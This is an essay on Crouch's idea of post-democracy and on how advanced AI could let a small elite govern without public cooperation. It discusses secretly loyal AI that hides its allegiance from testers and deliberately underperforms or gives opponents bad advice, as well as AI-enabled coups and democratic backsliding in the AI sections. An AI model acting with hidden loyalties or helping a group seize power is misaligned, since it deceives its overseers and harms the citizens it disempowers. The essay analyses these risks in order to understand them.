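# Elite-controlled AI in government: can democratic forms survive, and how would one tell the difference?

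## What separates democratic form from democratic substance?

Democratic form means the institutions and procedures of democracy: elections, parliaments, courts, changes of government and free debate. Democratic substance means citizens' actual ability to influence, contest and reverse what their government decides. The British political scientist Colin Crouch uses the term "post-democracy" for a society that keeps the form while a small political and economic elite makes the decisions that matter. When he introduced the idea in 2000, he was thinking of bankers, multinational firms and campaign consultants. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have since described a similar outcome with a different cause. A few people in control of very capable AI systems could run a state without most people's cooperation, and might see no reason to close its parliament.

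Greece and Italy in late 2011 show how a country can keep democratic form while losing much of its substance. Both governments were in a debt crisis and needed outside help. Crouch (2020) writes in *Post-democracy after the crises* that the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, together with an unofficial committee of big banks, chose a new prime minister for each country, and each parliament could vote for him or go without the help. Neither country suspended its constitution. Deputies debated and voted, newspapers argued, courts kept hearing cases, and both men took office lawfully. Crouch calls this account too simple, because the governments that fell also had doubtful democratic credentials.

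### Crouch's theory

Crouch first set out the idea of post-democracy in a Fabian Society pamphlet, *Coping with post-democracy* (2000), though his own later preface dates it to 2002. He expanded it into a book, published in Italian in 2003 and in English as *Post-Democracy* in 2004. Schenner reports in *A Comparison of Two Different Post-democratic Theories* (2015) that the French philosopher Jacques Rancière used the word in the 1990s for a politics of total consensus, in which an enlightened elite claims to deliver the common good on the strength of public confidence. This section uses Crouch's sense, which is the one that caught on.

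He modelled the term on "post-industrial". A post-industrial society still makes and uses industrial goods, he explained to Mark Carrigan, a blog editor at the London School of Economics, but the system's energy and inventiveness have moved elsewhere. Similarly, a post-democratic society keeps and uses all its democratic institutions, but they become "a formal shell" as the energy passes to small circles of politicians and business people. "Post" therefore doesn't mean "anti" or "non", and the term doesn't cover a country that cancels its elections.

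Crouch said the Western democracies were on the road to post-democracy, not that they had reached it. When Carrigan interviewed him again for *Post-democracy, post Brexit*, after the British referendum of 2016, he explained that there was still far too much lively politics for that. He told another interviewer, Stuart Brown, that the European Parliament came closest, with all the formal institutions but no real democratic life. The term therefore describes a direction in which some countries have moved further than others.

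It also describes how decisions are made, whatever their content and whether or not voters like them. Crouch told Carrigan that austerity was not in itself post-democratic, since any kind of political system can cut spending. As evidence of post-democracy, he cited the bankers who moved in and out of government in Washington and designed financial rules to suit their firms, and then the Greek austerity package that international authorities drew up with an association of leading bankers.

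Crouch attributes the drift to two root causes and insists that neither was anybody's fault. Globalisation moved the big economic decisions to a level that national electorates cannot reach, and the class and religious identities that people had once used to place themselves in politics lost their meaning.

The second cause did the most damage through the decline of the organised working class. Crouch (2019) explains in *Post-Democracy and Populism* that European party systems grew out of fights over who would count as a full citizen, and that those fights gave millions of people a political identity they hadn't had to think about. Universal suffrage ended the fights, but the loyalties lasted for a time. Then the industrial jobs disappeared. Mareta's summary in *Is it post-democracy; or maybe authoritarian neo/liberalism?* is that manual workers became fewer, their unions lost bargaining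 power, and no other group of working people emerged as a counterweight. People without a clear political identity find it hard to press demands on anyone.

Crouch draws something close to a prediction from this part of the theory. If old identities weaken with age, they should hold up better in Spain and Portugal, which became democracies only in the 1970s after harsh struggles over class and religion. Writing in 2019, he noted that both countries lacked a major xenophobic party despite high inequality and imposed austerity, while the rich Nordic welfare states all had one. The example is weaker now, since the historian Timothy Garton Ash, talking to Alasdair Craig, lists Vox in Spain among the main cases of the populist backlash, and Chega became the second-largest party in Portugal's parliament in 2025. A defender of Crouch could answer that the Iberian identities weakened a little later.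 That may be true, but if the theory fits either result, the Iberian case gives it little support.

In Crouch's account, global firms gain the political power that the working class loses. Large firms become political institutions, partly because they speak for a growing class of owners of capital and partly because they take over abilities the state used to have. This transfer happens through privatisation. A government that sells off or contracts out a service also loses the people who knew how to run it, and then depends on the firm's knowledge to regulate the firm. Citizens must then buy what they once held as a right. Mareta adds that accountability shrinks as services pass into private hands. Crouch singles out media companies because they can influence what people think about everything else.

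Politicians still have to win elections among voters they no longer know, so they turned to advertising and market research. In his pamphlet, Crouch describes the result as "a tightly controlled spectacle managed by rival teams of professional experts" (quoted in Chakrabortty, 2019, *Britain is mired in democratic crisis*). The campaign may be fierce and the outcome open, but the professionals have picked the questions in advance. In Crouch's account, politics becomes a game among elites again, as it was before the twentieth century.

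The evidence in Crouch's 2004 book is thin. Schenner, who is sympathetic to Crouch, notes that he offers no quantitative evidence and cites no studies or laws to support his account, and his publisher called the book a polemic. The book is most useful for its clear definition and plausible mechanism. Proof that any given country fits his account has to come from other sources.

Critics have mostly disputed the mechanism Crouch proposes. Mareta thinks he makes the state too passive, as if it were powerless against economic elites. She compares his theory with that of the German jurist Hermann Heller, who in 1933 described an "authoritarian liberalism" in which a strong state chooses to withdraw from social provision while still subsidising banks and heavy industry. On that view, governments themselves did the deregulating. Santino Regilme also assigns blame, in his case to a transnational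 class of billionaires. As Universiteit Leiden's *Santino Regilme in Public Seminar* (2025) summarises his argument, they have used offshore trusts, golden visas, media empires and regulatory loopholes to hollow out democratic substance while keeping its outward forms. Stephen Welch, whose *Hyperdemocracy* Schenner discusses, finds Crouch inconsistent. If capital has learned to resist democratic pressure, only its overthrow would help, yet Crouch seems to believe that better leaders might have kept their distance from business and still could.

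Welch has a point that blaming forces nobody controls is hard to reconcile with blaming leaders who chose badly. But the definition holds whichever cause turns out to be right, because one can ask whether a small elite makes the decisions behind working institutions without first settling whether that elite planned it.

### What Crouch changed in 2020

When he returned to the subject, Crouch thought he had made three mistakes. He had focused too much on "democratic moments", when political professionals lose control of the agenda, and neglected the institutions that protect democracy the rest of the time. He had underestimated xenophobic populism. He had also missed how far feminism already supplied the distinctive politics he thought the middle and lower classes of post-industrial society lacked.

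The first of these matters most for distinguishing form from substance. In 2004 Crouch had treated democratic institutions as a shell, but politicians later began to attack them. In November 2016 the *Daily Mail* put three senior judges on its front page under the headline "Enemies of the people" because they had ruled that Parliament was entitled to a vote on leaving the European Union, and some ministers repeated the phrase. Crouch reads the episode as a clash between two ideas of democracy. In the populist idea, the people speak on one day and a leader carries out their will, so anything that obstructs the leader obstructs the people. In the liberal idea, voters need courts, parliaments and an organised opposition because the leader might betray them.

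Looking back, Crouch writes that he had taken for granted a constitutional order that "safeguards democracy – and indeed disguises post-democracy as democracy". The same institutions can do both. A court that still hears cases against the government is a real protection, but it also makes a hollowed-out system look healthy from outside. Checking whether the courts are open is therefore not enough to tell democracy from post-democracy.

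Crouch also took back his optimism about the internet. In 2004 he had welcomed it as a tool that let civic groups organise against big corporations and media companies, a view he now calls naive. People with enough money can buy the technology to profile millions of citizens and send them messages that seem to come from many separate people but come from one source. Crouch finds it hard to imagine a more perfectly post-democratic politics, since the debate itself is staged. His preface deals with social media, not AI, but others have begun to address AI. Nasi (2025), in *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?*, treats the crisis of democracy as something AI might deepen, ease or overcome, depending on conditions.

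His tone had also changed. In the pamphlet he told ordinary citizens how to cope, but in 2020 he thought coping was too complacent and called for confrontation.

### Minimal and fuller democracy

Whether post-democracy is a defect of democracy or simply democracy depends on how one defines democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined it as a system in which competing elites seek office and citizens choose between them. In his view, citizens do not govern and, since most know little about policy, should not try. The political scientist Adam Przeworski has defended a similarly minimal definition, in which incumbents can lose an election and then leave office. Garton Ash offers a version he admits is crude, that the people can change the government.

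Przeworski defended the minimal view in a 1999 essay, arguing that the peaceful removal of governments is worth a great deal even if elections do nothing else. Losers who expect another chance have a reason to wait for it, and a vote count gives both sides a rough idea of who would win a fight, so they don't need to fight. The minimal view is also easy to apply, because an observer can count how often governments lose elections and leave office but can't count influence. Military governments tend to fail this test, as do regimes whose rulers hold elections they almost never lose. Post-democracy passes it, because Crouch's definition includes changes of government.

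Robert Dahl, the American theorist of democracy, argued that a fully democratic process requires more than an equal vote for all adults. Citizens also need effective participation, meaning real and equal opportunities to make their views known before the decision, an adequate chance to understand the issues, and final control of the agenda, meaning that they decide which matters come up for decision. Post-democracy does its harm by weakening citizens' control of the agenda. Voters may choose freely between two parties on many issues and still have no say on an issue that neither party will raise.

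Greece shows the gap between democratic form and substance. Greek voters changed their government more than once after 2011. In July 2015 about 61 per cent of them rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but within about ten days their government agreed to a new programme on similar terms. Greece was a democracy throughout on the minimal view, but on Dahl's view its citizens' control of the agenda had badly failed. However, voters in a debtor country cannot compel others to lend to it, and the creditor countries had voters too.

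In his earlier work, Dahl was more optimistic about ordinary people's ability to get their way. He described politics as bargaining among interest groups. A farmer may know little about foreign policy, but he knows what he wants on crop prices and backs the candidate who promises it. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, economists who distrusted government, replied that groups do not form so easily. In Schenner's summary of their view, strong economic interests organise best, join forces with the ruling elite and spread the cost of their favours over everybody else. Crouch's diagnosis is very similar, but his remedy was to give citizens more power over elites, while Buchanan and Tullock wanted elites to have less power to hand out. The complaint is harder to dismiss as left-wing disappointment when market liberals and a Fabian socialist agree on the problem.

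Some of democracy's current trouble may come less from hidden power than from parties that no longer match what voters care about. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski (2024) calls the "crisis" of democracy a crisis of representation, from which new parties are emerging. If he is right, the system may be repairing itself, though some of the new parties are illiberal in ways that worry him.

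### When delegation is democratic

Every large democracy works through delegates, so a country is not post-democratic merely because a few people decide important matters. If it were, no state would have democratic substance. Voters choose a parliament, the parliament supports ministers, and the ministers rely on officials and scientists. Unelected judges strike down laws, and central bankers set interest rates.

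Crouch explains why taking some decisions out of voters' direct control need not count against democracy. Power tempts those who hold it, so the interests of governors and governed can always diverge, and the governed "must retain the right to change their minds". Parliamentary scrutiny, the rule of law, independent statistical agencies and central banks, and guarantees for the opposition all follow from that. Voters can't judge a government's record on unemployment if ministers write the figures, so they are better off when ministers don't control the counting. The case for an independent central bank is similar, because a government facing an election has a motive to cut interest rates now and let prices rise later. Courts protect the next election from interference by those who won the last one. In each case, citizens give up direct control over some decisions and gain more control over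 the people who govern them.

Three conditions come out of this reasoning.

- **Authorisation.** A body that voters can remove has conferred the power by a public act, and has said what the power is for and where it ends.
- **Contestability.** People whom a decision affects can find out about it and about the reasons for it, and can challenge it before someone who did not make it and who is able to change it.
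- **Revocability.** An elected body can take the power back by a known procedure, and could actually manage without the delegate if it did.

| Delegate | Authorisation | Contestability | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Parliament's support after an election | Questions in parliament, lawsuits, the press | A vote of no confidence or the next election |
| Courts | Constitution and statute | Appeals, published reasons, open criticism | New legislation or a constitutional amendment, but no dismissal of judges for an unwelcome ruling |
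| Central banks | A statute with a stated goal | Hearings, published minutes, outside economists | A change to the statute |
| Expert agencies | A statute or a minister's commission | Published methods, rival experts | Ministers can reject the advice, parliament can close the agency |

A delegation can meet one condition and fail another. Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary won a two-thirds majority, which under Hungarian law was enough to rewrite the constitution. Crouch describes how the party used this power to put the courts under political control. The party was fully authorised to make the change, but the change removed a place where people could contest the government's decisions.

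All three also come in degrees. A parliament can quickly amend an ordinary central bank law, but changing the European Central Bank's basic mandate requires every European Union member state to ratify a new treaty. Contesting a decision also costs money. Garton Ash observes that equality before the law means little when many people can't afford a lawyer and corporations spend millions on theirs.

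Revocability is the condition most likely to hold in law but fail in practice. Suppose a ministry has the legal right to cancel a contract for running a benefits system but no longer employs anyone who could run it. The minister will never use that right because the ministry couldn't take over the work. Crouch associates this loss of capacity with privatisation, and it can happen without bad faith by the ministry or the contractor.

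One has to ask these questions of whoever actually decides. An observer who asked them only of the Greek and Italian prime ministers in 2011 would have found nothing wrong, because their parliaments had given them their authority and could withdraw it. But the unofficial committee of banks had no such authority from anyone, no Greek or Italian citizen could appeal against its view, and neither parliament could dismiss it.

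### The objection that government is always elite government

A long line of thinkers would say that what Crouch describes is not new. McManus (2026), in *Can Elite Rule Be Reconciled with Democracy?*, reviews a book by the political theorist Hugo Drochon on writers who argued a century ago that a small minority governs in every democracy. Their politics ranged widely, as Vilfredo Pareto was a free-market economist, Robert Michels a socialist, and Gaetano Mosca a conservative jurist. Michels studied the socialist parties of his day, the parties most committed to equality, and found that their full-time officials ran them. More recently, the political scientist Jeffrey Winters has gone further, arguing that representative politics enables oligarchs rather than restraining them, according to d'Ancona's *Democracy's terrible secret*.

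If they are right, there was never any democratic substance to lose, and Crouch is nostalgic for the middle of the twentieth century. He concedes part of this, writing in 2019 that the old labour movement was essentially male and saw the problems of all working people through the eyes of the "breadwinner". But in 2020 he attacks the nostalgia of the populist right, which suggests that his own position does not rest on nostalgia.

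Crouch's best reply, which doesn't depend on the past, is that democracy can flourish only if movements that the elite's political managers have not processed can occasionally shock the system and raise questions the elite would rather not discuss. His recent examples are feminism, environmentalism and xenophobic populism. This test can be applied to a country even if everything Michels wrote about officials is true, because elites may govern everywhere, but in some places outsiders can force them to act. Drochon reaches a similar position, which he calls dynamic democracy. He holds that elections, parties and the rule of law are worth defending because they give people a way to fight over power.

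I find— rather, most readers will find—two difficulties in the reply.

Xenophobic populism passes the test, but by 2019 Crouch regarded it as an extreme extension of post-democracy. He answers that a movement's arrival refreshes democracy, however rude the newcomers are, but its continued presence does so only if it accepts the constraints that would let someone else shock the system later. This revision seems fair, and it adds to the test the protective institutions he had neglected in 2004.

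The other difficulty, which is harder to repair, is that politics can be lively to no effect. Crouch took lively politics as a sign that post-democracy had not yet arrived. But Anton Jäger's *Hyperpolitics*, reviewed in Political Quarterly, is subtitled *Extreme Politicization Without Political Consequences*, and Crouch's own remarks on staged online opinion suggest the same problem. An elite can carry on as before despite marches, furious arguments and even a change of government. So a shock should count only if it made those in power do something they would otherwise not have done. That is much harder to observe than political activity, and political scientists have approached it indirectly, by comparing what governments do with what richer and poorer citizens tell pollsters they want.

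## How could AI let a small group govern without many people's cooperation?

The elites in Crouch's account could ignore what the public wanted, but they still needed its labour. Somebody in Athens had to collect the new taxes, process the pension cuts and police the demonstrations against both. Rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse, delay, strike or leak. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence by doing the work of government, so that rulers would no longer have to persuade people to do it.

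### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce what the state taxes, so each group has some power that no constitution gave it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson mentioned a case from Ghana in which soldiers took power but later handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed.

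Whether a coup succeeds also depends on cooperation. Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. The plotter therefore has to make everyone believe he has already won. He can capture the radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the generals support him. Or he can call the generals together, tell them they have all agreed to a coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each general takes the others' silence for consent. A tenth of an army can beat the rest this way, as long as the rest never find out that they are the majority.

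If Singh is right, a government's dependence on cooperation also protects people less than one might hope. People can hate a government and still obey it for years because each expects the others to obey, so mass refusal is rare. In a democracy, individuals in the right posts may matter more, because a single officer can refuse to give the order to fire, or a single official can send a document to a newspaper. A ruler with a fully obedient AI workforce would not have to worry about either.

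### Loyalty and access

Forethought's argument has three parts: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

An AI system has singular loyalty when it is openly built to obey one leader or small group over laws and institutions. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Suppose an army in an arms race replaces soldiers with robots. The engineers have to decide whom the robots obey, and the head of state, as lawful commander, has a good claim. They also train the robots to follow the law, but nobody decides whether the law or the head of state comes first when they conflict. The robots will then obey some illegal orders.

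It is hard to write a better rule for when an AI system should refuse orders. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is, and the system may lack the context to judge who is right. An army can't use a system that refuses whenever it is in doubt, but one that never refuses will carry out a coup if ordered to. Davidson points out that nobody has ever expected a drone to check whether its orders are legal, so existing practice favours obedience. He thinks an American president could make a legal case for robots that obey only the commander-in-chief, though a shaky one, because the Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military.

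Secret loyalty is the same obedience, hidden from the people who use or oversee the system. Forethought sees company executives as the most likely source of it, because a president can demand loyalty in public, but the head of an AI company can hardly ask an army to buy weapons that obey him. A chief executive could first replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to its successor, until the company supplied one to the military. The plan depends on having no witnesses, and in 2025 too many people worked on a leading model for anyone to do this unnoticed.

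Small versions of secretly loyal AI already exist. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, developers can train hidden loyalties into freely downloadable models in ways that testers without access to the model's internals miss. A summary of the same work, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, lists nation-states, corporations and executives among the possible beneficiaries. It also cites a commercial product, Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If so, Grok was not secretly loyal in the strict sense, which requires someone to have created the loyalty on purpose, but a deliberate case could look much the same to users.

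Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. Companies have good reasons to withhold a model that excels at hacking or weapons design from the public, and perhaps from most of their own staff. But a chief executive can exempt himself from the restriction, and a head of state can demand an exemption on national security grounds. Automating research narrows access further, because researchers whose work has been automated no longer need the model.

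Openly obedient AI staff, secretly loyal AI systems and exclusive access to the best AI each make the others easier to get. An executive can use openly obedient AI staff to build hidden loyalties into later systems. A president with the best AI adviser can ask it how to get a reluctant legislature to approve obedient systems. A secretly loyal system can give its master exclusive access to its full abilities by performing badly for everyone else, or by giving his opponents poor advice.

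Davidson thinks an elected leader could succeed with singular loyalty alone, because he would not need a brilliant strategy once the army's robots obeyed him. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. It might be if superintelligent AI could quickly design and build a private army, but he calls that one of the more science-fiction versions of the argument. Someone with exclusive access to a superior AI adviser would more likely use it to get loyal systems installed.

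### A coup and a slow takeover

A military coup is abrupt, illegal and immediately obvious. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by soldiers or other elites between 1950 and 2010, but almost none in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle. A plotter could command them openly, build secret loyalties into them, hack them or secretly build his own. Davidson suggests that controlling 10 per cent of them might be enough if the other 90 per cent were designed not to intervene in a constitutional crisis.

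Democratic backsliding is slower. An elected leader does it from inside the system by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the laws to move power to his own office. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though they would struggle to say exactly when it changed.

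AI could reduce a leader's need for other people's cooperation long before robots serve as soldiers. Most governments lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce tax law or building regulations in full, but only against his opponents. He could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse orders or leak information, including those whose job is to check him, such as the staff of an electoral commission. If his AI adviser were better than his rivals', he could win elections by larger margins and find unnoticed gaps in the constitution.

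Backsliding also has the advantage of needing no secrecy. A company that hides a loyalty in its AI has to keep it hidden for years, and someone may invent a better test for it in that time. But a president can publicly claim at every step that he is entitled to do what he is doing. Davidson expects him to use as little force as he can, because he benefits if people still see his rule as legitimate.

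In one Forethought scenario, the leader eventually dissolves the legislature, though nothing in the mechanism requires him to. If he no longer depends on anyone's cooperation, he may lose very little by keeping it.

### When inequality becomes extreme concentration

Some people will become richer and more influential through AI without ending democracy. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs distinguish such gains from extreme power concentration. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire such power, they severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

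A few firms hold a great deal of power over AI hardware, but they have not severely disempowered most people. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's share of AI chip sales by value was 83 per cent in early 2026, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This concentration might help somebody acquire much more power, but governments can still tax these companies, regulate them or break them up.

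A police state that jails its critics disempowers a majority even without AI, but often not permanently. Dictators fall when their allies turn on them, people stop working or fighting for them, a foreign rival grows stronger, or they die. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI might keep a regime in power in each case. Loyal AI systems could replace the allies, and automation could make the workers and soldiers unnecessary. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could keep foreign rivals behind, and a government run by AI could continue to apply a leader's values after his death. Society might also come to rely on these systems too heavily to switch them off.

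Entrenchment is the most important part of this definition and the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about the future. Observers can count chips now and see when a government bans protests, but they can be certain that nobody can reverse an arrangement only after people have tried and failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

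### What the argument needs from the technology

In April 2025, Forethought wrote that all three risk factors depended on AI much more capable than any that existed at the time. By late 2026, some of the premises still required AI much more capable than what existed, but others no longer did.

| Premise | Does it need AI well beyond the systems of late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Engineers can openly build a system to obey one leader | No. It takes authority over the engineers |
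| AI can do most of an organisation's routine desk work | No, where people can easily check the results |
| A government can use AI to enforce laws selectively | Not for going through records. Arrests and court cases still need people |
| A model can hide a loyalty that shows only in particular circumstances | No |
| A hidden loyalty can adapt to new situations and spread through later generations of AI | Yes |
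| AI can run a ministry without human judgement | Yes |
| Machines can replace soldiers in general | Yes |
| One group can keep a large lead for years | Yes, and its rivals must also fail to catch up |

AI companies have gone furthest in replacing their own staff's work with AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures the companies have published about themselves. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company adds to its codebase. AI led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, when about 30,000 AI agents were working there at any one time. Other AI systems do most of the checking, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week, of which people read about 50. People still set the general direction and decide whether to release a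 model, but the leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

Pistillo and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research fear that people will lose control to AI, but the stage just before that matters more for elite rule. At that stage, AI does the work and checks it, while a chief executive and a few committees still make the decisions. Staff can no longer exert power by refusing to work, and the leaders keep all of their own power. AI companies have not reached this stage, since people still lead most of the research at Anthropic. But this is the arrangement Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described, and it is arriving first in the companies that build the AI everyone else uses.

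These figures may not apply to governments. Software is unusually easy to automate because a test can show whether the code runs, and a company can reorganise without passing a law. A tax office has to handle appeals and follow statutes on who must sign what. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that armies already use leading models on classified networks and for help with targeting. However, a model that helps to choose a target has not replaced the soldiers.

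AI is also better at some kinds of work than others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their team's first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Much of government is open-ended too, as no test can show that a budget is the right one. But this limit may protect citizens less than it seems to, because a ruler who sets the goals himself can rely on his own political judgement and use AI to carry out his decisions.

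### Would people resist?

Nearly everyone would lose out if a handful of people took control, including most of today's generals, judges and billionaires. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, lists this as one of the main reasons for optimism. People with power usually fight to keep it, and in a democracy voters and the press have power too.

But people have to see the danger in time to refuse. Each step towards an automated state has an ordinary justification, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival army. Refusal is most effective before the machines arrive, but their eventual purpose is unclear then, and by the time it is obvious, a strike may no longer stop anything. The danger may also arise without a plot. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Hadshar, Hadshar thinks rising inequality and a gradual loss of people's ability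 to understand events could be as dangerous as a deliberate grab for power.

Until the AI systems are in place, a leader depends on the people who install them. Engineers have to train the systems, officials have to sign the contracts, and judges have to allow it. In Forethought's scenario of an automated executive branch, officials resign and the press protests, but the president prevails and the courts give way. That is possible, but it assumes the leader has already weakened his opponents. Davidson is most pessimistic about China and Russia because most of the checks on their rulers are already gone. Resistance has a much better chance in a democracy with working courts, provided it comes while contracts and training rules are being decided, a stage few citizens follow.

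Some political scientists doubt that AI can control a hostile population at all. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out that real dissidents are rare, so even a good system for predicting who they are will mostly accuse innocent people. Suppose one person in ten thousand is a threat and the system judges 99 per cent of people correctly. In a population of a million, it will flag about 99 of the 100 real threats and nearly 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat. If the regime makes the system less sensitive, it will miss more real opponents. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

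The arithmetic is right, and better computers won't change it while dissent stays rare and the error rate stays anywhere near 1 per cent. But how much political harm the errors do to a regime depends on how much it needs people. Ten thousand false accusations are a serious problem for a ruler who has too few investigators and whose soldiers are related to some of the accused, but a smaller one for a ruler with unlimited AI investigators and no human soldiers. Local officials who distort the figures would also be among the first people such a ruler replaced. The objection therefore applies strongly to present-day surveillance states, but less to the future that Forethought describes.

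Anastasopoulos and Lian's Iranian example supports both points. Street cameras that detected women without a headscarf did not stop women from defying the dress code, or millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived because armed men, including foreign militias, killed protesters, possibly more than thirty thousand of them. It depended on these men rather than on AI to survive, but that dependence did not protect the protesters, because enough men were willing to shoot.

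### Would institutions move too slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations adopt AI decades after its invention. Writing with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they still expected the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see existing institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

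If procurement rules, incompatible databases and unions delay automation by years, a leader who wants an automated state may leave office before it is built, and courts and legislatures will have time to write rules about whom the systems obey. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that the government of any established democracy will soon be able to do without many people's cooperation.

 

Forethought replies that crises and competition speed up adoption. An army that fears defeat will not wait decades for a weapon its enemy already has, and governments at war or in a pandemic skip their usual checks. A leader also doesn't need to automate everything, so adoption could be slow across government as a whole but fast in the few offices he cares about most. A few battalions have been enough for past coups, and for democratic backsliding he might need only the prosecutors, the tax inspectors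 and the electoral commission.

### Would rival developers check one another?

If several companies have AI of similar strength, none can overpower the rest, and a president's opponents can get AI advice as good as his. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI may not speed up AI research enough for one developer to get far ahead.

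Forethought expected the number of leading AI projects to shrink because training costs keep rising, a government might merge the top projects for security, and the first company to automate its research could leave the others behind, though none of this is certain. Davidson also has doubts about a takeover by a company, because an army's equipment will run on hundreds of different systems, and a company might find it impossible to keep hidden control of them all while military reviewers look for foreign sabotage. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that an executive who can train an AI to hide its loyalties has to wonder whether it is hiding some from him. Davidson didn't think this would stop a company that already trusted its models, but he agreed that real worry about misalignment would make executives hesitate.

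Competition does much less to restrain a head of state. His opponents may have equally good AI, but they can't install it on the army's robots or give it an official's legal authority to stop a payment or open an investigation. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for any one company to build a secret loyalty into all of it. But if the government requires every supplier to make its AI obey the same person, all the suppliers will deliver systems that do.

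## Is elite rule through AI the same thing as post-democracy?

Forethought's Rose Hadshar fears that AI could concentrate power, but she doesn't expect people in a country like the United States to lose the vote. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, recorded on 18 December 2025, she described a future in which elections continue but decide very little. Crouch had been warning of something similar for 25 years, and he thought citizens could still escape it. If Hadshar's future is just post-democracy with better technology, its citizens should be able to escape it too.

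### Hadshar's scenario

In this scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, as they often do today, but they leave more and more of this work to AI systems run by big technology companies. The systems are biased, so the candidates they select approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job any more, so people live on state benefits, and the candidate who promises the best benefits wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and decide what the country invests in. They also influence what people read and eventually what people believe, for instance about whether AI systems deserve rights.

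Elite rule through AI could come about without a robot army. Hadshar imagines AI companies, their chip suppliers and their host governments becoming more powerful than everyone else, because a company that can run millions of AI workers is in effect ten or a hundred times its old size. These organisations compete by striking deals and turning the public against their opponents, and the number that matter may shrink over time. Inside each one, AI may replace the staff and leave a small group at the top in control. The scenario ranges from mild versions, where a fairly broad set of organisations ends up in charge, to extreme ones, where a handful of people do.

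Crouch had already described most of this, including the managed campaigns, the staged debate and the decisions made elsewhere. He and Hadshar both use Russia as an example. She mentions it as a country with elections but no democratic government, and in 2019 he called Vladimir Putin post-democratic for using democratic institutions while making sure they had no content.

Crouch's voters, unlike Hadshar's, still worked. They had lost their unions, but they drove the trains and paid income tax. They also had a grievance after 2008, when governments cut public services to pay for rescuing the banks. Hadshar's voters have no such grievance, and because they get richer every year, they may produce fewer of the popular movements that Crouch counted on to shock the system occasionally. They might still produce some, since environmentalism, one of his examples, arose in prosperous countries.

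### The two accounts compared

| | Crouch's post-democracy | Elite rule through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the elite? | Politicians and the corporate rich, especially bankers | Heads of AI companies and of governments |
| What weakens citizens? | They lose their political identities, and big economic decisions move out of national reach | Their work loses its value |
| Does anyone intend it? | No, though some people gain | Not necessarily, but Hadshar thinks someone probably will |
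| How fast does it come? | Usually over decades | Possibly within years |
| What are the institutions for? | Making the elite's decisions look democratic | The same, and choosing between benefits |
| Can citizens reverse it? | Yes, with difficulty | Perhaps not |

The elites gain their power in similar ways in both cases. In the interview *Five minutes with Colin Crouch* (Carrigan, 2013), Crouch said that the response to the financial crisis had shown how much countries depended on their banks, so the banks came out of their own failure with more power. An AI company that did most of a government's work would have similar power over it. But the banks also depended on the public, which paid for their rescue.

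Intent is a poor way to separate the two accounts. Crouch blamed nobody for post-democracy, not even the people who gained from it. Hadshar also worries about impersonal pressures, and she told Qureshi that she is not sure how to distinguish a structural force from an adversary. If she had to choose, she would worry more about powerful people who pursue this outcome on purpose. She thinks such people will probably exist, because powerful people already act strategically and she sees no sign that they will stop when the stakes are higher.

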